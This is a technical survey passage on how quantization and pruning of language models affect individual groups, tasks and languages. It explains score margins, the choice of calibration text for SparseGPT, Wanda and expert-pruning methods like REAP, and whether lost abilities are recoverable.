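In language models, compression does not always harm the same kind of group. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports that an overall measure of social bias barely changed under compression, while the results for particular groups shifted in both directions with no clear pattern. A group's size or status therefore does not reliably predict how compression will affect it, so the effect needs to be measured for each group.

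### Why close decisions change first

A model that chooses between answers scores each one and picks the highest. Compression changes all the scores, but the choice changes only if these shifts overcome the margin, which is the gap between the top two scores. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the exact condition for the top two answers to swap: the runner-up's score must rise, relative to the leader's, by more than the margin. If every score moves by less than half the margin, the choice stays the same.

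Suppose compression adds random noise to the gap, and the noise follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of a swap is then Φ(−gap / 0.5), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Original gap | Gap divided by noise | Chance that the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6 | about 1 in a billion |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
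| 0.2 | 0.4 | 34% |

If two groups of questions face the same noise and every gap is either 3.0 or 0.2, the group with more small gaps will have more changed answers. About 1.7 percent of answers will change in a group where 5 percent of questions have the small gap, compared with about 14 percent in a group where 40 percent do. These figures measure how many answers change, not how much accuracy is lost, since some of the original answers may have been wrong.

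Rare, hard and poorly learned cases tend to have small gaps between the model's top two options. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that language models taking multiple-choice tests had smaller gaps on average for wrong answers than for right ones, and that quantization changed a larger share of the wrong answers. The formula for loss also suggests that uncertain cases are more vulnerable. For a two-way choice, Tran and colleagues show that the upper limit on the loss's curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of the options. This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99 percent sure.

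In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the bell-curve formula on reward models, which score candidate answers so that a system can choose between them. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit quantization, at least 89 percent of the choices that changed had an original score gap of less than twice the noise. The formula predicted somewhat too many changes in every combination. The formula also helps explain why small models are more fragile. In one family, 25 percent of the choices made by a model with 0.6 billion weights had gaps that small, compared with 7 percent for a model with 8 billion.

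The formula worked less well for language models that judge answers by naming the better one. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6 percent of choices would change, but 37.6 percent did, including many where the gap should have been large enough to prevent a change.

The noise model has less support for pruning than for rounding. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a model with 421 million weights that picks from a list of named options. Under 4-bit rounding, a randomly chosen answer that changed had a smaller original gap than a randomly chosen unchanged one about 91 percent of the time. They also fitted a straight line relating the gaps before and after compression. For rounding, it predicted the share of changed answers to within 1.1 percentage points. For scattered pruning and for the removal of layers or parts of layers, it missed by as much as 9.0 points. Removing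 parts of a network can push many scores in the same direction, which random noise with an average of zero does not describe.

In the same experiments, answers to unfamiliar questions changed much more often. With six layers removed, the model changed 0.9 percent of its answers on the kinds of task it had trained on and 9.1 percent on questions from public tests. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that severe damage also weakens the link between gaps and changes. In its tests of 8-bit versions of several models, the gap predicted which answers would change when a version kept its accuracy, but severely damaged versions changed confident answers too.

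### Parts of a network that few inputs use

Methods that rank weights by their average importance can remove weights that are crucial for a few inputs. Suppose that removing one component raises the loss by 2.0 on one input in a thousand and has no effect on the others, so the average loss rises by 0.002. Removing a second component raises the loss by 0.01 on every input. Ranked by average, the specialised component appears five times less important than the second.

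Wanda can make the same choice, because its ranking depends on the typical size of each input. An input that equals 10 on one token in a thousand and zero otherwise has a root-mean-square size of about 0.32, so Wanda ranks the weight on that input below an equal weight whose input is always 1. Calibration text with more of the rare tokens could reverse the order.

Language models contain parts that matter mainly for rare tokens. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) fixed individual units in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models at their average activation and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1 percent of the units had an unusually large influence, and no such group stood out for common tokens. The researchers did not compress the models, so their results show where pruning could do harm without measuring how often this happens.

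*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct test. Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, to estimate the curvature of its average loss. A direction is a set of weight changes in fixed proportions, and it looks flat on average if moving the weights along it barely changes the loss on most inputs. Different facts may depend strongly on different directions, so each of these directions has little curvature when averaged over all the text. They removed the flattest directions from parts of three late layers and compared the edited model with the original.

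| Type of task | Share of original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

Editing the model reduced its accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy changed by only a few points for the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent for the names of company chief executives. The edited model also made an arithmetic error in one school mathematics problem, where it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

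This matches the pattern in compressed language models, which often get worse at recalling facts from memory and doing written mathematics but can still answer from a supplied document. But the edit targeted flat directions, in layers that the researchers had chosen because removing them suppressed memorised text. Ordinary pruning removes a different mixture of weights and may also damage reasoning.

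### When pruning improves a score

Removing parts of a network that matter for only a few inputs can also improve it. The network may have used some of its capacity to memorise mistakes in its training data, and anything that reduces this memorisation is a form of regularisation. Merullo and colleagues trained an image model on data in which 10 percent of the labels were random, then removed flat directions without retraining. The share of false labels that the model reproduced fell from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

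Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated the effect of removing weights from the benefits of extra training. Their method removes some weights, retrains the network and repeats the cycle many times. As a control, they gave dense networks the same extra training without removing weights. On a standard set of small images, the control matched the pruned networks until fewer than about 1 percent of the weights remained, so the improvement in scores did not come from removing weights.

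The result changed when the researchers made some of the training labels random. Pruning then improved accuracy by 5.2 percent with 15 percent of the labels random and by 34.6 percent with 60 percent random, more than extra training alone could. The pruned networks fitted the examples with unchanged labels well but fitted those with random labels badly. In *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) proved that moderate pruning before training can improve a network's performance on new data, but that removing too many weights reduces it to random guessing.

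Jin and colleagues also dispute the earlier findings on fairness. They sorted training images into 20 groups by how strongly each image influences learning, and found that pruning reduced a group's accuracy only at relatively high sparsity. They attribute this harm to the network's smaller size rather than to pruning itself. Their finding depends on how the images are grouped, because an average over a twentieth of them could hide losses in a particular class or among a few people. Their explanation also offers little reassurance to someone deploying a pruned model, since the model is smaller either way.

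One-shot pruning of a language model involves no extra training, so a small improvement in its score needs more scrutiny. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend comparing the original and compressed models question by question. Only the questions that exactly one model answers correctly help show which is better. If compression made no real difference, each model should get about half of these right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √(f / N), where f is the share of such questions and N is the total number of questions.

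With 1,000 questions and a typical f of 10 percent, the standard error is 1 point, so chance would often produce a gain or loss of up to 2 points. Someone who tries ten equally good compressed versions and reports the best can expect an apparent gain of about 1.5 points from luck alone, if their errors are independent. Larger tests can detect much smaller changes. Kübler and colleagues found real losses as small as 0.3 percent. The gains with false labels and in Merullo and colleagues' image model are much too large to be this noise. The improvement in Kolluri and colleagues' speech system is less certain, because they trained each version only once and their significance test does not account for differences between training runs.

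Losses in small groups of test questions are hard to detect. If only 100 questions cover a rare skill, chance alone could move the score for that skill by about 6 points in either direction.

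## How does the calibration text decide which abilities survive?

Most one-shot pruning methods score each weight by how much it contributes on a small sample of calibration data. A weight that matters only for code looks useless if the sample contains no code. Changing the sample therefore changes which weights the method removes and which abilities degrade, even if the model, method and sparsity stay the same.

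### What the method tries to preserve

One-shot methods usually compress one layer at a time. Write W for the layer's table of weights and X for its inputs on the calibration text, with one column per token, so that the dense layer outputs WX. The method searches for a sparser table Ŵ that gives nearly the same outputs:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², where Ŵ has at most S non-zero weights

The quantity to minimise is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of outputs. GPTQ applies the same objective to rounding. The formula does not account for whether the model's answers are correct or for any text outside the sample.

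To see how the sample enters, take the weights behind a single output and list the change in each of them as δ. The error for that output is then

δᵀ (XXᵀ) δ

The table XXᵀ has one entry for every pair of inputs, which is their product summed over all the calibration tokens. It plays the same role here as the Hessian in the formula for a group's loss. A change adds a lot of error if it affects inputs that the calibration text activates strongly, and none if it affects only inputs that the text never activates.

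Suppose an output has three weights, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Their inputs are 4, 2 and 0.1 on task A, and 1, 2 and 3 on task B. Removing a weight subtracts its product with its input from the output, so the squared errors are as follows.

| Weight removed | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.5) | 4.0 | 0.25 | 2.13 |
| Second (1.0) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Third (0.8) | 0.006 | 5.76 | 2.88 |

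A developer who calibrates on task A removes the third weight, which adds almost no error on A and 5.76 on B. One who calibrates on both tasks equally removes the first weight, which adds 4.0 on A and 0.25 on B. The mixed sample gives a lower total error but moves most of the damage to A. Equal shares of text do not protect the two tasks equally, since the mixed sample leads to the same choice as calibrating on B alone. Removing the third weight adds the least error only when task A supplies more than about 58 percent of the tokens.

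Wanda's score for a weight w is |w|·‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the summed squares of that weight's input over the calibration tokens. The squared score is exactly the error from removing that weight alone. In the example, the scores are 2.0, 2.0 and 0.08 on task A, and about 2.06, 2.83 and 2.40 on both tasks together. Wanda's two choices therefore match those in the table.

SparseGPT also changes the surviving weights to compensate. With H = XXᵀ, removing weight m and optimally adjusting all the others adds a squared error of w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm to the layer's output, where [H⁻¹]_mm is the m-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. When the inputs are uncorrelated, this error equals the square of Wanda's score. When they are correlated, adjusting the other weights can partly make up for the deleted one, so the error is smaller. SparseGPT approximates this calculation by moving across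 the table and adjusting only the weights it has not yet reached.

The adjustment ties the model more closely to the calibration text. In the example, the dense outputs are 4.08 on A and 4.9 on B. After the first weight is removed, changing the other two from 1.0 and 0.8 to about 2.03 and 0.28 restores both outputs exactly. But suppose a task C, absent from the sample, has inputs 0, 2 and 0. Because its first input is 0, removing the first weight alone would not change its output. The adjustment raises that output from 2.0 to about 4.05, a squared error of 4.2. Real samples contain far more tokens than a layer has inputs, so no adjustment can fit them perfectly and the distortion is milder.

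### Calibrating on a model's own reasoning

The choice of calibration text is especially important for reasoning models, because most of what they process is their own output. A mathematics problem may take up a few lines, while the model's working runs to thousands of tokens. If the calibration text contains only web pages or problem statements, X describes inputs the model will rarely process in use.

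*Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple remedy called Reasoning-Aware Compression. The unpruned model first answers the calibration problems, writing up to 8,192 tokens for each. The pruning method then collects activations from both the problems and the model's written reasoning, and prunes as usual.

The researchers compared three samples of about a million tokens each: English web text from the C4 collection, problem statements alone, and problem statements with the model's own working. The next table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, which they pruned with SparseGPT. The unpruned model solved 93.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems and took 23 minutes to complete the test.

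| Calibration text | Accuracy at 30% sparsity | At 40% | At 50% | Minutes for the test at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 90.4 | 89.0 | 74.4 | 135 |
| Problem statements | 92.2 | 89.8 | 81.2 | 116 |
| Problems and own reasoning | 93.4 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 35 |

At 30 percent sparsity, the differences are only two or three times the standard error of a single score. At 50 percent, calibrating on the model's own reasoning instead of web text recovers more than four fifths of the loss. It also removes most of the slowdown caused when damaged models write much longer answers. The best pruned version still took 50 percent longer than the dense model, so removing half the weights had not yet saved any time.

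Lucas and colleagues also compared the dense model with two pruned models that had the same number of weights, one calibrated on problem statements and the other on reasoning. They ran the same text through all three, using problems left out of calibration, and compared the final layer's activations token by token. As the three-weight example would suggest, the model calibrated on problem statements was slightly closer to the dense model on the problem statements, and the model calibrated on reasoning was closer on the working, which is far longer.

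Calibrating on text about the right subject does not always preserve an ability. After half of Qwen3-8B's weights were removed, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 56.4 percent with calibration on web text and 47.0 percent with calibration on mathematics problems. Calibrating on the model's own reasoning gave 86.2 percent, compared with 96.2 for the unpruned model. The source of the reasoning also matters, but less. When Lucas and colleagues pruned the 7-billion-weight model using reasoning written by a larger model from the same family, it scored 87.6 percent, compared with 90.0 when they used its own.

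Even with well-chosen calibration text, pruning reduces performance more on harder tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 7-billion-weight model scored 37.4 percent before pruning. At 50 percent sparsity, it scored 9.9 percent with web text, 22.8 percent with problem statements and 28.3 percent with its own reasoning about programming problems. The best of these is 76 percent of the original score, compared with 96 percent on MATH-500. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B solved 63.3 percent before pruning. The pruned model solved 3.3 percent after calibration on web text and 50.0 percent after calibration on its own reasoning. With so few problems, the 63.3 and 50.0 percent figures each have a standard error of about 9 points.

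Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same idea on the same 7-billion-weight model in *Think Before You Prune*, and added a selection step. They had the dense model answer each mathematics problem 16 times and discarded any problem it got right more than 75 percent of the time. For each remaining problem, they kept a correct answer of middling length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after SparseGPT removed half the weights.

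| Calibration text | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 93.0 | 92.3 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| Web text | 89.4 | 78.3 | 21.7 | 26.6 |
| Published worked solutions | 90.8 | 86.7 | 31.3 | 24.4 |
| Model's own reasoning | 91.6 | 89.0 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| Selected own reasoning | 91.1 | 89.9 | 39.2 | 38.8 |

The choice of calibration sample heavily affects competition mathematics but hardly affects school mathematics. The selection step helps less than switching to the model's own writing. Its largest gain, 4.9 points on AIME, is about three of the 60 problems. Whether the calibration answers are correct matters little. On the three hardest tests, the average score was 41.3 percent after calibration on correct answers and 40.6 percent after calibration on wrong ones.

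In a further control, Xiang and colleagues deleted the long working from the model's answers in the calibration text and kept only the final write-up. The average over five tests fell from 60.1 to 55.7 percent, no better than with published solutions. All the calibration problems were mathematical, yet including the working also protected scores on GPQA-Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics. The calibration text may therefore need to resemble the way a model writes while it reasons, more than the subject it reasons about.

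The GPQA-Diamond results also hint that SparseGPT's adjustments can do harm. Replacing web text with published mathematics solutions lowered the score from 26.6 to 24.4 percent under SparseGPT, but raised it from 16.9 to 26.9 percent under Wanda, which does not adjust the surviving weights. In a second model, the score fell from 14.1 to 9.5 percent under SparseGPT and rose from 8.6 to 9.6 percent under Wanda. The adjustments may have overfit the mathematics, a risk Shin and colleagues described in 2024. But the evidence is weak, because the first drop is small for a test of 198 questions, and several scores are so far below the 25 percent expected from guessing that the models must often have failed to give a usable answer.

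Lucas and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, and Xiang and colleagues tested mathematics and science. Neither team tested ordinary conversation, languages other than English or recall of facts, so if calibrating on reasoning moved damage to those abilities, these experiments would not have detected it. The method also did not fully preserve reasoning. Even with the selected reasoning as calibration text, pruning lowered the average score of an 8-billion-weight Llama reasoning model from 64.8 percent to 49.6 percent.

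### Deciding which experts to delete

In mixture-of-experts models, the calibration text decides the fate of whole sub-networks. The method of Lasby and colleagues, called REAP, gives expert j the score

S_j = average of g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖ over the tokens x for which the router selects expert j

Here f_j(x) is the output of expert j and g_j(x) is the weight the router gives it. The method deletes the experts with the lowest scores. For tokens that would have gone to a deleted expert j, the router selects another expert i instead, and the main part of the resulting error is at most g_j(‖f_j‖ + ‖f_i‖). Since the replacement differs from token to token, Lasby and colleagues score only the deleted expert's term, g_j‖f_j‖.

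REAP averages each expert's contribution over only the tokens that reach it. Suppose that, over 1,000 calibration tokens, the router sends 200 to one expert, which adds 0.5 to the output each time, and two to another, which adds 10 each time. Ranking by frequency deletes the second expert because it receives far fewer tokens. Ranking by total contribution also deletes it, because its total is 20 and the first expert's is 100. REAP keeps this specialist because its average contribution is 10, compared with 0.5 for the first expert.

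Removing the experts a model uses least often can eliminate nearly all of its ability at a task. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model built for programming. Its average score on two sets of programming problems fell from 63.6 to 1.0 percent when they removed the least-used experts, but only to 61.9 percent when they used REAP to choose which experts to remove.

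REAP still depends on the sample. If the calibration text contains almost no code, a programming expert's score comes from whatever other tokens reach it. Lasby and colleagues found that accuracy on code collapsed after calibration on web text, and that several of the compressed models could not produce coherent output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in *AIMER*, using REAP with about 4.2 million calibration tokens. A version of Qwen3-30B scored 61.9 percent on code before compression. With half its experts removed, it scored 4.6 percent after calibration on web text and 59.0 percent after calibration on programming exercises.

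Calibrating on the wrong text can harm an ability more than removing experts at random. When Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from ERNIE-4.5-21B, a Baidu model, REAP calibrated on web text reduced its code score from 55.7 to 12.6 percent, while random removal reduced it to 41.6. Random removal probably did less harm because it spares most of the experts that matter for code, whereas a ranking based on web text selects them for removal. On Qwen3-30B, with the same share removed, REAP with web text scored 58.9 percent and random removal 55.4, so the risk of using the wrong text depends on the model as well as the size of the cut.

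Including examples of a skill in the calibration data does not guarantee that the skill survives. For the largest models, Lasby and colleagues added function-calling examples and records of software repair to the data. They then pruned Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion weights. The results, in percent, were as follows.

| Test | Dense model | Quarter of experts removed | Half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
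| Programming problems | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Tool use over several turns | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

After half of Kimi-K2's experts were removed, its programming score barely changed, but its score on multi-turn tool use fell by more than half. Ranking experts by the total size of their outputs, instead of by REAP's formula, gave a similar tool-use score of 17.3 percent, so the formula is probably not the cause. The calibration recipe worked better for Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose score on the same test fell only from 38.0 to 37.1 percent. These are single runs, and Lasby and colleagues did not vary the share of tool-use examples in the calibration text, so the results don't show whether more of them would have preserved Kimi-K2's tool use.

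### Narrow or broad text?

A developer who knows what a model will be used for has good reason to calibrate it on text typical of that use. *OMP-MoE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest examples. Its method selects the experts to keep one at a time, each time adding the one that most reduces the gap between the kept experts' combined output and the full layer's output on the calibration text. With half the experts removed, Qwen3-30B solved 53.1 percent of GSM8K problems after calibration on Wikipedia text and 89.8 percent after calibration on mathematics. The dense model solved 89.1 percent.

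In Li and colleagues' tests, the calibration text mattered more than the ranking method. They also tried REAP and a third method, EASY-EP, on the same mathematics text, and models compressed with the three methods solved between 88.8 and 89.8 percent of the problems. After calibration on code, the compressed models scored between 87.2 and 89.6 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, down from 93.3 percent.

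Narrow calibration text is a problem when the model has several uses. Liu and colleagues calibrated REAP on web text, on code and on mixtures of the two, keeping the total amount of text constant, and used it to remove half the experts from Qwen3-30B. The last row of the table shows their own method, which uses no calibration text. For the writing score, a larger model graded answers to 146 prompts.

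| Calibration text | Code | Open-ended writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 61.9 | 64.4 | 73.7 |
| Web text | 4.6 | 22.6 | 62.8 |
| Code | 59.0 | 28.5 | 59.6 |
| Half code, half web text | 54.5 | 32.9 | 66.6 |
| One quarter code | 54.7 | 30.1 | 67.0 |
| No text (AIMER) | 36.1 | 41.3 | 63.8 |

Mixing in web text lowered the code score by about 4 points and raised the multiple-choice score by about 7, a trade-off many developers would accept. But the right proportion varies between models. In ERNIE-4.5-21B, also with half the experts removed, the code score fell from 43.4 percent with an equal mixture to 30.1 percent when only a quarter of the text was code. No mixture helped writing much, and the best writing score was about half the dense model's.

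An ability can survive calibration on text that does not resemble it. The Qwen3-30B version that scored 4.6 percent on code after calibration on web text still averaged 84.9 percent on two mathematics tests, close to the dense model's 86.2. The method used to rank experts can also reverse which abilities survive. With the same web text, ranking experts by the total size of their outputs left writing at 52.2 percent, far above REAP's 22.6, but reduced mathematics to 34.1 and code to zero.

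This result for mathematics seems to conflict with that of Li and colleagues, who saw a large loss after calibrating on general text. But they used a different version of the model, a different selection method, Wikipedia instead of web text, and about one sixteenth as many tokens. The type of general text may matter by itself. When Xiang and colleagues compared Wikipedia with two collections of web text, their pruned reasoning model averaged 45.3 percent with Wikipedia and about 51 percent with either web collection.

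### The case for text that resembles the training data

Some researchers argue for broad calibration text even when the task is known. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how to prune GPT-OSS-20B for developers who cannot predict what their users will ask. They kept the experts that best reproduced each layer's output on 64 calibration passages, then tested the pruned model on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, and on MMLU.

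| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 40.8 | 58.5 |
| Web text | 38.9 | 61.7 |
| Private corpus, many subjects | 40.5 | 61.1 |

Calibrating on competition mathematics gave the best mathematics score, and calibrating on web text gave the best MMLU score. The private corpus, made up of Traditional Chinese documents in 26 subject areas, came close to the best on both. Salim and colleagues conclude that text resembling the pretraining data, the broad text from which a model first learns to predict tokens, can match or beat text chosen for the task. They suggest this is because training pushes the router to spread tokens evenly among experts, which may leave many experts doing overlapping work, and a broad sample is enough to identify the duplicates.

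These results are a weak basis for choosing calibration text for other uses. Scores for the three samples differ by at most 3.2 points, on tests that do not require long written answers. Liu and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores varied little with the calibration text, from 59.6 to 67.0 percent, while code scores ranged from 4.6 to 59.0 percent. It is also odd that all of Salim and colleagues' pruned versions beat the dense model. When Li and colleagues used the same selection method to remove a quarter of the experts from GPT-OSS-20B, its MMLU score fell from 56.6 to 54.7 percent.

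Earlier work gives mixed support for calibrating on web text. Bandari and colleagues (2024), cited by Lucas and colleagues, compared seven datasets and found that the usual web text was rarely the best choice. Ji and colleagues (2025) found that pruning works better when the calibration text is closer to the model's training data, and suggested having the model write that text itself. Salim and colleagues cite this finding to support using web text, while Xiang and colleagues cite it to support using a model's own reasoning. The two readings are compatible if the relevant training data includes the later stages of training, because web pages poorly represent the training of a model that has learned to write long chains of reasoning.

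Researchers also disagree about how much text to use. Salim and colleagues kept 24 of the 32 experts in each layer and found no consistent benefit from enlarging the sample beyond a few dozen passages. Li and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B, and their average score on eight multiple-choice tests stayed between 61.2 and 64.3 percent as they varied the sample from 16 to 256 passages. But when Liu and colleagues used REAP to make the same cut, increasing the web text from 0.5 to 2.1 million tokens substantially changed the scores on half their benchmarks, raising some and lowering others. Their benchmarks include code, mathematics and writing, so an average over multiple-choice tests may again have hidden the variation. More text of the same kind evidently does not correct a sample that leaves out an important use.

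### Does the language of the text matter?

Salim and colleagues also tested whether English calibration text can preserve a model's abilities in other languages. They evaluated the pruned model on translated exam questions in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. When they removed a moderate share of the experts, calibrating in English worked about as well as one could hope in all seven languages. When they removed more, performance fell faster in the other languages than in English, which suggests that a mismatch between the calibration and test languages matters more when few experts remain. Calibrating on English web text instead of exam questions similar to those in the test slowed the decline slightly in every language.

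They infer that the experts in this model divide the work more by concept than by language, though they did not examine which experts each language uses. If they are right, a developer with little text in the target language can follow their recommendation to begin with English text and then check the result on tasks in the target language.

The finding may not hold for languages with little training text, because all seven languages tested are widely used online. The test also consists of multiple-choice questions, whereas Wen and colleagues measured the 21-point loss in Swahili on a test with free-form answers, after a different kind of pruning that removed individual weights. Salim and colleagues' experiment does not show whether adding Swahili to the calibration text would have reduced that loss, or how much it would have lowered performance in English.

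### Pruning without calibration text

Ranking experts by their weights alone avoids the need to choose a sample. AIMER, the method of Liu and colleagues, divides the average absolute value of an expert's weights by their root mean square. An expert with weights 1, 1, 1 and 1 scores 1, while one with weights 2, 0, 0 and 0 scores 0.5. The method deletes the experts with the highest scores, whose weights are most similar in size. Multiplying all of an expert's weights by the same number doesn't change its score, so the ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the weights within each expert.

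The argument that experts with evenly spread weights are dispensable is empirical, with no strong theoretical reason behind it. Liu and colleagues compared the experts' outputs on web text before and after pruning and found that the remaining experts were less alike than the original set, which suggests that AIMER mostly removes near-duplicates. Repeating the measurement on code gave a similar result. AIMER ranks the experts of Qwen3-30B in 1.3 seconds, while REAP takes almost three hours.

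When used to prune Qwen3-30B, AIMER preserved code ability far better than REAP calibrated on web text, but far worse than REAP calibrated on code. It had the best writing score in that comparison, 41.3 percent, but averaged 57.9 percent on mathematics, against 84.9 percent for REAP with web text. With half the experts removed, the model still lost abilities unevenly, keeping 87 percent of its multiple-choice score, 67 percent of its mathematics score, 64 percent of its writing score and 58 percent of its code score. Liu and colleagues recommend AIMER for models whose future use is unknown, but accept that pruning for a particular task may still require calibration data.

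## Is a lost ability erased, or only harder to bring out?

When a compressed model fails a question the dense model could answer, it may have lost the information or skill it needs, or it may still have the ability but no longer turn it into an answer. A better prompt or a different way of choosing tokens may bring out a remaining ability with little effort, but only retraining can help if the ability is gone. Experiments have found both cases, and which one is more common depends largely on what the pruning removed.

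### Recognising an answer and producing it

To separate the two cases, Wen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B the same questions in two formats, before and after Wanda removed half its weights. In open generation, the model wrote a short answer using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In multiple-choice scoring, it compared the right answer with three wrong ones. The test used 200 questions in each of nine languages, and the comparison covers only those that the dense model got right in both formats. The table shows how many of these the pruned model still got right in multiple-choice scoring but got wrong in open generation.

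| Language | Recognised but no longer produced (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 12 |
| Russian | 34 |
| Arabic | 35 |
| Swahili | 39 |
| Bengali | 50 |

Few questions failed in both formats. The average over all nine languages was 28 percent, and two other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, averaged 39 and 50 percent.

We can learn little from these figures about facts stored in the weights, because every prompt included a passage containing the answer. The experiment tests whether a model can find and extract a phrase from a passage. The multiple-choice version may also be too easy. The wrong options were answers to other questions, so many of them probably did not appear in the passage, and a model could often succeed by picking the option that did. Using wrong options spelled similarly to the correct answer made almost no difference, but these also came from other questions.

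The marking of written answers, by contrast, was strict. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the dense model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The second answer was marked wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century. Some of the lost answers may therefore have become vaguer rather than false.

The model's probabilities give more direct evidence. For answers the pruned model could recognise but not produce, Wen and colleagues ranked all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary by probability and found that the correct first token had a median rank of 3.5. For questions that the dense model had already failed, the median was 17. Pruning had thus typically moved the correct token from first place to third or fourth, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, no longer chose it.

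If the right answer is still among a model's most probable ones, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities should sometimes produce it. Each model answered 100 questions per language this way, ten times per question.

| Measure | Dense model (%) | Pruned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer is right | 46.9 | 37.8 |
| At least one of ten sampled answers is right | 57.0 | 56.3 |

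Pruning lowered the score by 9.1 points with greedy decoding but by only 0.7 with ten attempts. Sampling produced a correct answer for 31 percent of the questions the pruned model had failed with greedy decoding, compared with 20 percent for the dense model. This is consistent with many of the pruned model's failures being near misses. These figures are an upper limit on what sampling could achieve for a user, because someone has to pick the right answer out of the ten.

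Adding one solved example to the prompt is more practical, since it requires no such choice. It narrowed the gap between the dense and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have worked partly by showing the expected answer format. If so, the original loss was less serious than it looked, though the remedy is just as useful.

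Bengali and Telugu fit this account less well. Taking ten samples recovered 59 percent of the greedy failures in Swahili but only 12 percent in each of the other two, and the solved example narrowed the Bengali gap only from 10.0 to 7.5 points. Bengali also had the highest share of answers that the model could recognise but not write, so picking the right answer from four options does not show that the model can be made to write it. Wen and colleagues suggest that pruning erased more ability in languages whose script the tokeniser handles badly.

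Some small models are another exception. In Qwen3 models with fewer than 8 billion weights, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as open generation, which suggests that the pruned models had lost the answers altogether. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Phi-3-mini is also small and its open generation fell more than its multiple-choice accuracy. Calibrating on text in all nine languages instead of English alone improved both the multiple-choice and open-generation scores, but they stayed about 44 points apart.

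### Reasoning that does not stop

A short answer fails when the model ranks one wrong token highest. A reasoning model can fail in more ways, including by never answering. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in models pruned with SparseGPT, with the models' own reasoning as calibration text. They used problems that the dense DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had solved from the two hardest levels of MATH-500, and allowed 16,384 tokens for each answer.

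| Weights removed | Correct (%) | Never finished (%) | Finished but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 77.8 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 25.6 | 67.5 | 7.0 |

Between 50 and 60 percent sparsity, the share of unfinished answers more than quadrupled, while the share of wrong answers barely rose. At 60 percent sparsity, 93.5 percent of the answers the model finished were correct. That figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the problems it finished were probably the easier ones.

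The pattern is different for programming, where wrong programs were common at both sparsity levels and failure to finish became the main problem only at the higher one. At 50 percent sparsity, the same model finished with a wrong program on 24 percent of the problems that the dense model had solved, and failed to finish on 11 percent. At 60 percent sparsity, the figures were 27 and 48 percent.

To test whether pruning destroys a model's ability to stop reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned models the dense model's complete working and measured the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the dense model had written it. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-weight model gave the marker a probability of 0.998 at 50 percent sparsity and 0.957 at 60 percent, and almost none at earlier points in the text. Up to 60 percent sparsity, then, the model still responds correctly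 to a finished argument, but its own working often never reaches one. At 70 percent, the probability fell to 0.036, so severe pruning damages the stopping signal itself.

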